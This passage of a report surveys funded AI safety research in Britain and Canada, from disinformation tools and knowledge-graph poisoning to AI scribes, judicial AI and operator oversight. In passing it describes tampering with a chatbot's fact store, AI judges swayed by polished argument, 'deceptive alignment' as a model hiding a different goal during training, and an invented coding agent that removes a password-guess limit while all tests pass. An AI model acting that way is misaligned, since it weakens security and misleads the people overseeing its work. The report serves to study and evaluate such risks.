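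Participants from government, charities and universities discussed the report at the British embassy in Warsaw on 27 February 2026. Ofcom has since responded to a consultation on crisis protocols under the Online Safety Act, the British law on what platforms must do about harmful content. But according to PoliticsHome, the charity Full Fact had called for a crisis framework since the Covid-19 pandemic, so the Turing team deserves at most part of the credit. Full Fact has since worked on the subject with money from the UK AI Security Institute too. It wrote *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* with the University of Westminster under the institute's later Challenge Fund, which is separate from the 20 seed grants.

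### CIPHER and the search for foreign interference

In Canada, Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist, and Brian McQuinn, who studies social media in armed conflict, set out to build a tool that watchdogs could use to spot foreign influence campaigns. According to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain*, pro-democracy groups had said they urgently needed such a tool but lacked the expertise to build one. Buntain, a researcher at Maryland, joined the project.

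The software scans foreign media sites for dubious claims, and a human fact-checker assesses what it finds, according to Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026). It also groups similar claims into narratives, looks for signs of coordination and tracks each narrative over time. In February 2026, the tool covered only Russian campaigns. McQuinn expected to add campaigns in Chinese and said the tool could also look at the United States.

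At least one intended user, Marcus Kolga, still uses the tool. He runs DisinfoWatch, a Canadian organisation that monitors foreign disinformation, and he tested an early version against his own 20 years of experience. He told the Kyiv Independent, in *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*, that the tool was "scarily accurate" and that an analysis that used to take half a day to a day now took a few hours.

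However, Kolga is not an independent judge, because he is one of the experts whose knowledge shapes the software and who review its output. He had also worked with McQuinn before. His test mainly shows that the software's results match his own judgment. An error rate measured by people outside the project and covering the campaigns the software missed would be much better evidence. Human reviewers can discard false alarms, but they have no chance to correct the software when it fails to flag a campaign.

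McQuinn, Taylor and Buntain founded a company, Cipher AI, in October 2025, four months after CIFAR announced the grant. According to BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*, McQuinn wanted to move faster than a research centre can. The company published its first report, on the movement for Alberta to leave Canada, with DisinfoWatch on 6 May 2026. According to the report, disinformation had not created the movement, which dates from the 1970s, but Russian and American sources were amplifying it. McQuinn said the Russian material was constant and covert, while open American material was becoming the largest source of disinformation aimed at Canada.

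Analysts have to judge covert and open material differently. If a Russian account poses as an Alberta farmer, an analyst can show that the speaker is lying about his identity, whatever he says about independence. If an American commentator supports the separatists under his own name, the analyst has to decide whether his claims are false or merely unwelcome. Counting such posts does not show whether they changed any Albertan's mind. Polls put support for independence below 30%.

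Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist at McMaster University, told BetaKit that he distrusts any central technology for deciding what is true, because a company or government may set its parameters to suit itself. His own laboratory is developing a rival detection platform, so he presumably thinks better governance can solve the problem. His concern largely applies to Cipher AI, which is exploring pilot projects with government and commercial organisations it has not named. The company also hopes to sell to federal departments, which must now have a strategy on disinformation.

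This differs from the original plan, which Brooks described as distribution through a global network of civil society organisations. A volunteer group that monitors propaganda can pay much less than a ministry. The platform also relies on proprietary language models, whereas a British team would have had to release any software from its grant under an open-source licence. But CIFAR paid C$100,000 for only one year, and the tool will need funding for updates after that because propagandists constantly change their methods. A company with government customers may keep the tool going for charities as well, depending on what Cipher AI charges them.

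### Checking claims one at a time

CIPHER is for analysts who watch whole campaigns. The British project led by Michael Bronstein at Oxford, with Reihaneh Rabbany and Shenyang Huang of McGill and Mila, is about AI agents that help ordinary readers decide whether to believe a single claim. The UK AI Security Institute described the project's purpose as providing tools that help users assess how reliable content is.

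*Veracity* (2025) presents one such tool, an open-source program from researchers in Canada that combines a language model with agents that search the web. A user enters a claim, the agents look for relevant pages, and the model uses them to assess the claim and explain its answer. The explanation is as important as the verdict because it lets users examine the reasons and reject them. The developers called the program ready for practical use, but said it still needed work on complex claims, languages, context and better ways to measure the credibility of sources.

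A fact-checker that searches the web is only as good as the pages it finds, and in a crisis credible pages can be hard to find. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*, McDonald, a co-author of the Turing report, said that journalists may need hours or days to verify a report, while AI-generated falsehoods begin to shape opinion almost at once. In the first hour after Southport, a search for the suspect's name might have returned Channel3Now and little else. Grok also has web access, and it still made the mistakes that Stockwell collected. A tool like Veracity should therefore be much more useful for a rumour about vaccines, on which there are decades of evidence, than for one about an attack that morning.

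One way round this is to check new claims against a trusted store of facts, but attackers can tamper with the store. Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung are studying this problem in knowledge graphs, which hold facts as links between things. Suppose one link records that Dr Lee works at Northside Clinic and another that Northside Clinic is in Halifax. A chatbot asked which city Dr Lee works in follows both links and answers Halifax. If someone changes the clinic's city to Moncton, the chatbot will give the wrong city for every doctor at the clinic, even though the doctors' own entries haven't changed.

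The team planned to use adversarial training, in which developers plant false links and train the software to handle them, and to test how well the defences work. But clinics do move, and a genuine update can look identical to an attack, so software that rejects too many changes will keep sending patients to the old address.

### Chatbots that change minds

If a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs, it can probably talk them into some as well. The best-known evidence that chatbots can reduce false beliefs comes from DebunkBot, which argues with people about conspiracy theories they believe. In a September 2024 study in *Science*, 2,190 people talked to it, and their belief fell by 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later.

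Two of that study's authors, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, are on Jean-François Godbout's team in the second Catalyst round. According to Davidson, the team will run experiments with Canadians in English and French to test how well AI corrects factual mistakes, then use the results in teaching materials and open-source tools such as Veracity. Veracity came out nine months before the award, so it is not a result of this grant.

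The team will also examine the ethics of tailoring a correction to how a person thinks. One reader may want statistics about vaccine safety, and another may want a nurse's account of a ward. Tailoring might correct more mistakes, but it also means choosing whatever is most likely to work on that person, as a propagandist does. A correction seems defensible to critics of mere persuasion if it gives true reasons and lets the reader check them, but not if it relies on knowing which readers never check anything.

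Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will also measure chatbots' power over political attitudes. Most evidence on persuasion by chatbots comes from single conversations, although many people talk to the same system every day. Sevi and Mekik plan a survey experiment in several waves with a nationally representative sample of voters. They will compare repeated conversations with single ones, and will try to determine whether any difference arises because people come to trust a familiar chatbot or because the chatbot uses what it has learned about them to tailor its arguments.

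Suppose one conversation moves voters by 4 points on a 100-point scale, five conversations with a chatbot that remembers nothing move them by 6, and five with one that tailors its arguments move them by 9. Tailoring would then account for 3 of the extra 5 points. The other 2 might come from familiarity with the chatbot or from hearing more arguments. A group that talked to a different chatbot each time would help to separate these causes, since its members would hear as many arguments without getting to know any one system. The researchers will also have to track who drops out, because if voters who dislike the chatbot leave after the second wave, the results will overstate its persuasiveness.

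Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson at the University of Waterloo will study whether one AI system can protect people from bias in another during public consultations, where governments ask citizens for their views. Participants may rely on AI for information, and human reviewers are often too slow to check it. The researchers will test "red-team" safeguards, which look for bias and counter it while people are still deliberating. They plan to run large survey experiments and mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens who study and discuss a question before giving their opinion.

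Fact-checking would miss much of what the researchers are looking for. If a city asks residents about closing a street to cars, an AI briefing could list five drawbacks and one benefit, all true, and leave most readers opposed. A red-team system might add the missing benefits, but somebody has to decide what a balanced briefing looks like, and a checker built on the same model as the briefing may not flag the imbalance. Van der Linden's worry about who sets the parameters applies here too, though in a consultation the government asking the question may also choose the safeguard.

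### Fake evidence in court

People can submit fake AI-generated images or videos to courts as evidence, and lawyers or litigants can file documents that a language model wrote and that contain invented material. Forgery is not new, but Bagheri told Brooks that people can now do it at scale and with little effort. His co-director, Maura Grossman, said that a decision about a video can determine whether someone goes to jail.

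Their Solution Network includes specialists in computing and law. The team wants anyone in the court system to be able to use its free, open-source tool, including people who represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer, let alone a video expert. Grossman wants the tool to be transparent and to indicate when its result is uncertain.

Invented case law is fairly easy to catch because cited judgments can be checked against legal databases, but synthetic video is much harder to detect because no such register exists for videos. The team would be content with a tool that gets "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way" towards ruling out synthetic content. Whether that is good enough depends on how rare fakes are. If 20 of every 1,000 videos are fake, a tool that catches 70% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones will flag 14 fakes and 49 real videos, so more than three-quarters of its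 warnings would be wrong.

Such a tool could still help a judge choose which videos to send to an expert, since 63 is far fewer than 1,000. But it would be dangerous if a judge or an unrepresented defendant took a warning as proof. An uncertain result is also risky, because a party could use it in court to discredit genuine footage. The design of the on-screen message may therefore matter as much as the detector's accuracy, which is a good reason to have lawyers on the team. The project was at the proposal stage when Brooks wrote about it in November 2025.

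### Harmless speech that software treats as toxic

A filter can also remove harmless content. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University in Toronto and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the network on Nigerian Pidgin, with colleagues at Waterloo and the universities of Nigeria and Ibadan. In Pidgin, "we go chop am" can mean "we will eat it". Software trained mostly on standard English might mistake it for a threat to cut somebody up.

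A benchmark can measure this kind of mistake. A researcher could collect 1,000 harmless Pidgin messages, translate them into standard English and run both sets through the same filter. If the filter flagged 120 of the Pidgin messages and 30 of the translations, Pidgin speakers would face four times the risk of losing a harmless post. The test requires messages that are harmless, and only people who speak the language can judge that, so the team's network of citizens in Nigeria is essential to the project.

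Reducing the bias is harder than measuring it. If a platform made its filter less strict for Pidgin, more genuine abuse would get through, and most of the people it hurt would also be Pidgin speakers. Retraining the model on Pidgin examples avoids this trade-off, but it needs far more data, and only the company that owns the model can do it. Seyyed-Kalantari said the team wants to influence policy in Africa as well as build its toolkit.

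Ogbuokiri hopes the work will help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other varieties of English. The method would also work for them if speakers from each community judged what counts as an insult, though the Pidgin messages would be of little use.

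## Funded research on workplaces, public bodies and communities

Researchers on seven of the 40 projects, four British and three Canadian, study how organisations and communities can use AI safely. They treat safety as depending on staffing, training, rules and incentives as well as on the AI itself. Searches for results from the four British projects found talks, a conference and descriptions of the work, but no paper or report that clearly credits a grant. CIFAR's announcements of the three Canadian projects describe plans.

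### People who supervise AI

Caitlin Bentley's project at King's College London illustrates this view of safety. Ships and underwater robots increasingly steer themselves, for instance when inspecting offshore wind farms, while operators on shore manage several at once. According to the university's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025), operators who rely too much on the AI may lose the skills they need to step in when it misses a nearby object.

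An AI system might make one dangerous mistake in every 100 hours at sea, with a well-practised operator who catches 95% of them. One mistake would then get past the operator every 2,000 hours. If the supplier improved the AI so that it made a mistake only once in 400 hours, the operator might get so little practice that she caught only 60%. One mistake would then get past her every 1,000 hours, twice as often as before. A test of the AI alone would have shown only the improvement. The company could reduce the danger with regular drills or fewer vessels per operator, without changing the AI.

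*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, applies the same reasoning to AI in general. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) According to the paper, most AI safety research aims to make models more reliable, to set stricter requirements for them, or to audit and document them without checking that this makes anyone safer. Its suggestions include senior staff responsible for safety, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses. Safety audits of organisations were still uncommon in August 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

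Bentley works with Gordon Meadow and David Wavell. Their partners are SeaBot Maritime, which trains people to run autonomous ships, and the manufacturer Frontier Robotics. The team is designing simulated emergencies and training routes to keep experienced operators in practice. Some current qualifications take decades of training or experience, and the team hopes to show that newcomers could qualify sooner. It also hopes to open the work to people who have been excluded from seafaring.

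These two aims may conflict. If experienced operators cope with emergencies because of their years at sea, a newcomer trained only in a simulator may lack a skill the job requires. The team could test this by giving both groups the same unexpected failures in a simulator. The results would probably overstate how well both groups would cope at sea, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, while a real failure may come after months without incident.

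Bentley and SeaBot's chief executive, Meadow, described the project at a marine industry conference in June 2025, according to Electric & Hybrid Marine World Expo's *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* (2025). Meadow spoke about it again in April 2026 at ITEC, a military training conference. The summary in ITEC's *Evolving human-AI competencies* (2026) claims that competency-based training speeds up learning at every rank, but it doesn't include the number of trainees or any test scores. Because SeaBot is a training company, independent figures would be more convincing than its own.

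Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo at McGill University are studying a similar problem among software engineers, who increasingly supervise AI that writes, edits and debugs code. According to Brooks, they planned to collect engineers' experiences, design interfaces with them and test the results. They aim to develop a safety framework that helps engineers understand and control their tools.

For example, an engineer might ask an AI tool to fix a login fault and find that it has changed 14 files. The automated tests all pass, but one edit has removed the limit on password guesses, which no test covers. Reading all 14 files may take longer than writing the fix by hand, so the engineer has a strong reason to trust the tests. An interface could show changes to security code first, or require the tool to list the files it will change before it starts. But each approval takes attention, and someone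 who approves 50 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

Testing is the most important part of Cheung and Guo's plan because the interface that engineers say makes them feel in control may not be the one that helps them catch mistakes. The researchers could check this by planting known faults in AI-written code and counting how many the engineers find with and without the new interface.

### Unions as monitors

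Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, Work for AI Safety, is about how workers can spot and respond to risks from AI that their employer already uses. Workers are often the first to notice problems. For example, if scheduling software at a home care agency allows no time for travel between visits, carers will cut visits short, but their manager will see only a full timetable.

According to Queen Mary University of London's profile *Claudine Tinsman*, the project's postdoctoral researcher works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Together they are designing ways to monitor AI risks, which the team will turn into guidance for front-line staff. The work also seems to include the "AI risk training for union workers" that the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists among the programme's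 subjects.

Unions are a sensible place to start because they already have people who look for hazards. British law has let them appoint workplace safety representatives since the 1970s. Workers who fear for their jobs may also tell a representative things they would not tell a manager. But unions also negotiate over pay and job numbers, so an employer may suspect that a complaint about AI is a bargaining move. Fewer than a quarter of British employees belong to a union, so guidance that depends on representatives would miss most workplaces.

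Union representatives also had a guide to AI before the project began. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation whose board includes Neff, wrote *GWAIA* (2024) for the TUC to help representatives assess and monitor algorithms at work. Neff's team could add a way to combine representatives' reports. One representative who sees scheduling software fail cannot tell whether the agency chose bad settings or the product is faulty. If representatives at 30 employers record the same failure in the same way, the TUC can take it to the supplier.

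Queen Mary University of London's advertisement for the research post, *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Work for AI Safety* (2025), set an application deadline of 10 March 2025 and offered funding until February 2026 "in the first instance". Unless the university extended the contract, the person appointed had less than a year to recruit unions, work with them and draft the guidance. *Navigating AI at Work*, a 2026 conference paper on the publication list in the university's *Professor Gina Neff*, may have come from the project. Its title fits, but the list does not connect it to the grant, so this report does not count it as an output of the grant.

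### Councils and 50 sets of guidance

English councils have a lot of guidance on using AI. The UK government published around 50 guidelines, frameworks and policy documents on the responsible use of AI in the public sector between 2018 and 2024, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*. Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong, a researcher on the project, said the documents are useful in principle but do not explain how to carry them out. Brian Sheil leads the project with Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh.

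A planning officer might use a language model to summarise 400 residents' objections to a housing scheme. The guidance calls for transparency, which she could take to mean telling residents about the summary, publishing her instructions to the model, or letting councillors read the original letters. If the summary left out the one objection about flooding, only the original letters would help a councillor notice.

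The Cambridge team planned to analyse the government's documents, find out whether councils know about them and consider them relevant to urban planning, and study cases of councils using generative AI for planning. It would use this work to develop a framework for governing AI in councils. Oti-Sarpong named discrimination among the risks, so at least one British grant covers bias, although no winning title mentions it.

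Several members of the team helped organise a conference in Cambridge on 19 November 2025. Speakers discussed how English councils turn AI ethics into specific duties, and participants worked through a scenario about social care, according to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction's *AI on the Frontline*. The account does not name a funder or give an attendance figure. The university also pays some of the same researchers for related work through its ai@cam programme, so the conference cannot be credited to the grant alone.

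England has more than 300 councils, and a small team can study only a few within a year, but a small study can still be good at finding problems. If one council in ten has a particular problem, interviews at 20 randomly chosen councils have an 88% chance of finding it. Researchers can also use case studies to learn why an officer ignored the guidance, which a questionnaire might not reveal.

Small studies are much worse at showing how common a problem is. If two of the 20 councils had it, the true share across England could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Councils that agree to discuss AI may also be better prepared than those that refuse. The Cambridge study could therefore justify rewriting a confusing document, but ministers could not use it to estimate how many councils use AI unsafely. The same caution applies to Neff's work with union leaders, who probably take part because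 AI already worries them.

### Investigating AI incidents

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational behaviour at the University of Nottingham, wants to develop ways to investigate AI failures and learn from them. His model is aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents at length and publish their findings. Nothing comparable exists for AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that AI incident databases cover many industries and rely mainly on news reports, so they contain little beyond what journalists discovered.

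Macrae's *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, which predates the grant, contrasts air crash investigators, known as "tin kickers", with the popular image of a lone hunter of rogue machines. Macrae notes that American crash investigators have already examined failures of self-driving cars and automated driving systems, and that their work has begun to expose inertia and blind spots in organisations. Their recommendations do not always have an effect, and according to Macrae, Tesla did not acknowledge those that followed a fatal crash.

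The table applies the usual steps of an investigation to an invented case. A council uses a language model to rank repair requests. A tenant writes that the boiler's flame has turned yellow and the children keep getting headaches, both signs of carbon monoxide. The model ranks the message as routine, and nobody reads it for nine days.

| Step | What investigators do | What AI makes harder |
|---|---|---|
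| Report | Hear of the case from the tenant, or of a near miss from a clerk | Many AI mistakes look like ordinary bad luck |
| Preserve evidence | Save the message, its ranking, the model version and the staff rota | The supplier may already have replaced the model |
| Reconstruct events | Run the message through the saved version many times | The same message may get a different ranking each time |
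| Find causes | Ask why the model misjudged the message and why no person noticed | The council, the supplier and the model's developer each know only part of the story |
| Recommend changes | Advise the council to check a sample of "routine" messages every day | The council cannot change the model itself |
| Follow up | Check whether the council and the supplier acted | Investigators may have no power to insist |

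For the fourth step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that investigators trace a chain of causes, including choices in the agent's training and design and outside conditions such as the input it received. In the repairs case, the chain would include the model's training and the tenant's wording. Someone who treats safety as a property of organisations would also ask why the council stopped reading routine messages, and whether clerks had noticed earlier mistakes but had nobody to tell.

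Macrae had already worked on a version of this for healthcare. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* describes a 2023–24 project with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England. According to the University of York, the plan was to map the main types of incident, identify practical ways to investigate them and define the parts of a system for learning from them. Participants would work through a fictional failure in a simulation. The new project's title suggests that Macrae is extending this work to systemic AI incidents in general, using practices from aviation and healthcare.

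A shared system would reveal patterns that no single organisation can see. If the same product makes two serious mistakes a year at each of 50 councils, each council may blame bad luck, although the total is 100. But reports do not reduce risk unless somebody works out what caused the incidents, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. Aviation has far fewer accidents to investigate, whereas an AI investigator with hundreds of similar reports would need a good rule for choosing a few to study closely.

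*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies seven design features of an incident reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. Compulsory reporting should bring in more of the serious cases. A clerk who quietly corrects a model's rankings is more likely to report the problem if she can do so anonymously.

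Four searches found no paper, report or guidance from Macrae's grant, so people outside the project cannot yet judge how well air crash investigators' methods work for AI.

### Indigenous governance of AI

Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues want Indigenous communities to oversee AI themselves. According to Davidson, the team believes that current safety frameworks often overlook Indigenous rights and data sovereignty, a people's right to control data about themselves. Lemieux works with Jacob Taylor of First Nations University, Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation and Ethan Clark of Nationsfirst Technologies.

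They draw partly on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied common-pool resources such as fisheries and pastures. It is hard to keep people out of a fishery, and each fish one boat catches is no longer there for the others. Ostrom found that users of such resources often manage them well without a private owner or a government in charge. Successful groups tend to have clear rules about who belongs, let members help make the rules, have monitors who answer to the members, and start with small penalties.

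The other source is the Great Law of Peace, the founding constitution of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, whose councils seek consensus. The project also draws on the principle of seven-generation stewardship, under which people consider how a decision will affect their distant descendants.

For example, a community might record its elders' stories and let a company use them in a language-teaching app. Under rules like those Ostrom described, members would decide which stories the company may use and whether it may train other models on them. They could also see a log of how the company uses the recordings. The company might receive a warning for a first breach and lose access for a repeated one. The team intends to use decentralised infrastructure, so that no single company controls the records, along with privacy-enhancing technology. It plans to test the arrangement in a "living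 lab".

The team treats AI safety itself as a common-pool resource, which is an awkward fit because protecting one community from a harmful model does not leave less protection for others. Ostrom's theory suits the recordings better because, although copying does not use them up, it can cause the community to lose control over them.

It is also unclear how well one nation's law will suit another. The Haudenosaunee come from around the eastern Great Lakes, while the Secwepemc live across the continent in British Columbia. Ostrom's work suggests that rules should fit local conditions, so the researchers may need to give Secwepemc law at least as much weight as Haudenosaunee law if the test takes place in a Secwepemc community. Davidson did not say which community would host it. A single living lab could show that the arrangement can work, but the researchers would need to test it in several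 different communities to learn which parts work elsewhere.

### Certifying AI for professional jobs

Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang at the University of British Columbia are looking for a way to certify AI for particular professional roles, for example in healthcare or finance. According to Davidson, they think current regulations focus on technical malfunctions and provide no framework for such certification.

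Professional exams work reasonably well for people because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also read a clock and remember what a patient said two minutes ago. A model may pass the same exam and then fail at something simple, so its score is weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test. A company can also update a model overnight, so a certificate would have to apply to one version or expire quickly.

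Perla's team plans to test whether AI systems are economically rational, which roughly means that their choices are consistent. An AI financial adviser is inconsistent if it recommends an investment with "an 80% chance of keeping your savings" but rejects the same investment when a client describes it as having "a 20% chance of losing them". The team will also use behavioural game theory, the study of how real people act when the outcome depends on what others do. This could help to predict what happens when an adviser's clients panic, or when a seller's AI agent learns to manipulate the adviser.

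A certifier would have to check whose interests an adviser serves as well as whether it is consistent, because an adviser that always steers clients towards its owner's products could pass every consistency test.

Certifying one system for thousands of workplaces also changes the risk. If 10,000 human advisers each have a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule, about 100 of them will probably get it wrong. If one AI system with the same 1% chance replaces them all, probably no client gets bad advice about the rule, but there is a 1% chance that every client does. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but a regulator worried about systemic failure should still demand more of the AI system than of any one adviser, or require firms to use several different systems.

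## Funded research on health, finance, courts, transport and hazardous sites

Nine of the 40 projects, six of them British, concern settings where an AI mistake can injure people or make them lose their savings or a court case. Searches for results from the six British grants found talks, project descriptions and two short statements from a regulator, but no paper, dataset or finished report that credits one of the grants. CIFAR has described only plans for the three Canadian projects.

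### Language models that write patients' notes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If a busy doctor signs a draft that contains a mistake, the next doctor to open the record will treat the mistake as fact.

Haris Shuaib of the company Newton's Tree leads CLIO, a grant titled "Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight". It seems to fund a national project to assess the safety of language models that work as ambient scribes. The only available description of its subject is second-hand, from Francesca Tabor's *The Intelligence Layer*, a blog summary of a podcast.

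Tabor also described the company's monitoring system, which tracks the quality of a clinical AI product's input data, changes in its output, and changes in how staff use it. Changes in staff behaviour are hard to interpret. For example, if doctors corrected 30% of an AI scribe's drafts in January and 8% in June, the scribe may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

A hospital can find errors by comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, but one hospital will struggle to check enough notes to tell whether the error rate has changed. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a hospital that checks 100 a month will find two on average. If a software update doubles the error rate, it will find four on average, but it would find four or more by chance in about one month in seven even without the update. Twenty hospitals that pooled their checks would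 expect 40 errors before the update and 80 after it, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to explain. A hospital that deletes its recordings to protect patients' privacy could not make this comparison.

In *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview for the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), Shuaib said that hospitals are now "being held accountable for how those systems behave in production". His company sells the monitoring they would need for this. One web search found no results from CLIO and no hospital that had adopted anything from it, which is weak evidence that neither exists.

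### Patients who trust a kind chatbot

Michael Inzlicht's project at the University of Toronto is about how patients respond to AI-generated empathy. Davidson wrote that such empathy can improve clinical interactions, but that artificial care can also manipulate people's trust and undermine medical judgment. For example, a patient may be more willing to believe a chatbot that writes "that sounds frightening, I'm so sorry", even if it then recommends the wrong dose.

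The project's title calls this "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers normally use the term more narrowly, for a model that behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. The problem in Inzlicht's project doesn't require a hidden goal, because a developer could cause it by accident when training a chatbot to be pleasant.

Inzlicht plans large experiments to isolate the chatbot features that cause misplaced trust. He will use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before raising an alarm, to find where empathy makes decisions worse.

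Suppose patients read 200 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, 100 right and 100 wrong, and say which they would question. The table compares a neutral chatbot with two possible results for a warm one.

| Chatbot | Wrong advice questioned | Right advice questioned | Correct judgments | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
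| Warm, result A | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 76% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Warm, result B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |

H (for hits) is the share of wrong advice that patients question, and F (for false alarms) is the share of right advice that they question. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and a higher value means patients are better at telling wrong advice from right. The criterion is c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), and a value above zero means they are reluctant to question advice, right or wrong.

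Patients miss 40 pieces of wrong advice in both warm results, so counting only the misses would make the two look equally bad. In result A, patients can still tell good advice from bad but are less likely to object, so a reminder to check with a pharmacist might be enough. In result B, warmth has made it harder for them to tell the difference, and a reminder would also lead them to question more of the good advice. It would be better for the developer to change the chatbot or keep it away from such decisions.

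Result A could be an improvement. If 950 of every 1,000 pieces of advice are correct, patients would question 190 correct pieces and accept 10 wrong ones from the neutral chatbot, but question only 76 correct pieces and accept 20 wrong ones from the warm chatbot. Accepting more wrong advice in order to question less correct advice is reasonable for tips on sleep but terrible for insulin doses.

Inzlicht also plans to help design regulatory "circuit breakers" for healthcare. Davidson did not say what would trigger them but, judging by the example, the trigger should depend on how much harm bad advice could do. A chatbot might have to pass the conversation to a nurse as soon as a patient asks about changing a dose. The project began only in spring 2026.

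### Investors who follow the same advice

AEGIS, at the University of Edinburgh, has the least public information of the nine projects. The UK AI Security Institute published its full name, "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", and named its leaders, Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis. Two web searches found nothing more.

The name suggests a tool for investors, which is relevant to a safety programme because the UK AI Security Institute had named finance in its call as a sector where many users might act on the same incorrect output. For example, if 20,000 small investors use one guide that misreads a company's accounts and advises them to sell, their sales could push the share price from £10 to £9. If the guide treats a falling price as bad news, it would then advise more people to sell, and the price would drop again.

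Testing this guide on past prices would not reveal the problem, because nobody was following the guide when traders set those prices. Greater accuracy would make such mistakes rarer but attract more users, so each remaining mistake would do more damage. It is not known whether Serb's team studied this effect or concentrated on giving good advice.

### AI in judges' decisions

John Keers, a barrister, directs Ulster University's Centre for Legal Technology. According to Irish Legal News' *Ulster University researchers to examine AI in judicial decision-making*, his team received £200,000 for 12 months to work with judges, lawyers, policymakers and AI experts on ethical guidelines and policy recommendations. Keers told Ulster University that courts do not currently use AI to make judicial decisions and that safeguards should be in place before they do. The university said the grants programme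 received 451 applications, which would put the success rate at 4.4%, while the institute said only that it received over 300.

The project is about agentic AI, which might request documents, decide which ones are relevant and draft a ruling for a judge to sign. The judge would still be responsible for the decision, but would base it on a file the software had put together. If the agent left out a tenant's photographs of damp, the judge could read the draft carefully and still reach the wrong result.

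A separate Irish study, by Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin, found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree", according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). Good advocacy sways human judges too, and hearing arguments is part of their job. The danger is that a model responds to polished writing that has no bearing on the merits, which would favour whoever can pay for it.

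Before buying a system, a court could test whether the quality of the writing affects the system's verdicts. It could run 100 old cases through the system twice, keeping the facts and law the same but giving the claimant the better-written argument the first time and the defendant the better-written one the second time. If claimants won 62 cases in the first run and 38 in the second, the writing alone would have changed at least 24 verdicts.

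Keers's team discussed its work in London in July 2025 with senior judges, who would have to apply any guidelines, according to Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision Making* (2025). Keers and his colleague John McCord presented early insights in Vienna that month or shortly before, according to the university's *CLT Team Presents AI and Judicial Decision-Making Research in Vienna* (2025). One web search found no final guidelines and no court that had adopted any.

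In February 2026, the centre announced funding for another project, led by Vimal Dwivedi. Ulster University says the project uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a system meets a stated standard without revealing its data or inner workings. For example, a supplier could prove to a court that its software had passed a fairness test without handing over the model. The proof would not show whether the test was a good one, so judges would still need guidelines like those Keers planned. The seed grant did not necessarily lead to this project, though the two projects come from the same centre.

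### Artificial scenes for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars need many examples of dangerous events that cameras rarely record, such as a child running into the road at night in the rain. They can use AI to generate these scenes. Qian Lu, Vasile Palade and Huw Davies at Coventry University studied the risks of using this synthetic data. According to *Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development*, biased, inaccurate or unrealistic data could make individual cars less safe, and the effects could spread through whole fleets to traffic, emergency services and social equality.

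For example, a generator might learn from footage in which wheelchair users are always on the pavement. A developer could train a self-driving car on 50,000 street scenes from that generator without including one of a wheelchair user crossing the road. If the test scenes also came from the generator, the car would pass. More scenes from the generator would not help, but a small set of real footage of wheelchair users crossing might reveal the problem.

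The team planned to use IPG CarMaker, which simulates a single vehicle in detail, and SUMO, which simulates traffic on a road network. CarMaker could show, for example, that a car brakes sharply when wet tarmac reflects a street lamp, because its training scenes had unrealistic reflections. This would seem only a nuisance in a test of one car, but SUMO could show what happens when 300 cars of that model do it on the same rainy evening, and how long an ambulance behind them would have to wait.

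The researchers intended to produce a risk assessment framework with standard tests, ways to fit it into existing vehicle safety standards, and policy recommendations. They collaborated with HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering and testing company and a likely user of the framework. Coventry valued the project at £253,000, more than the programme's £200,000 limit, probably because the figure includes costs that the university paid itself. According to Coventry University's *Systemic AI Safety via Risk Assessment of Synthetic Data*, the project finished on 31 January 2026. One search found no papers that credit the grant.

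### Refineries and chemical plants

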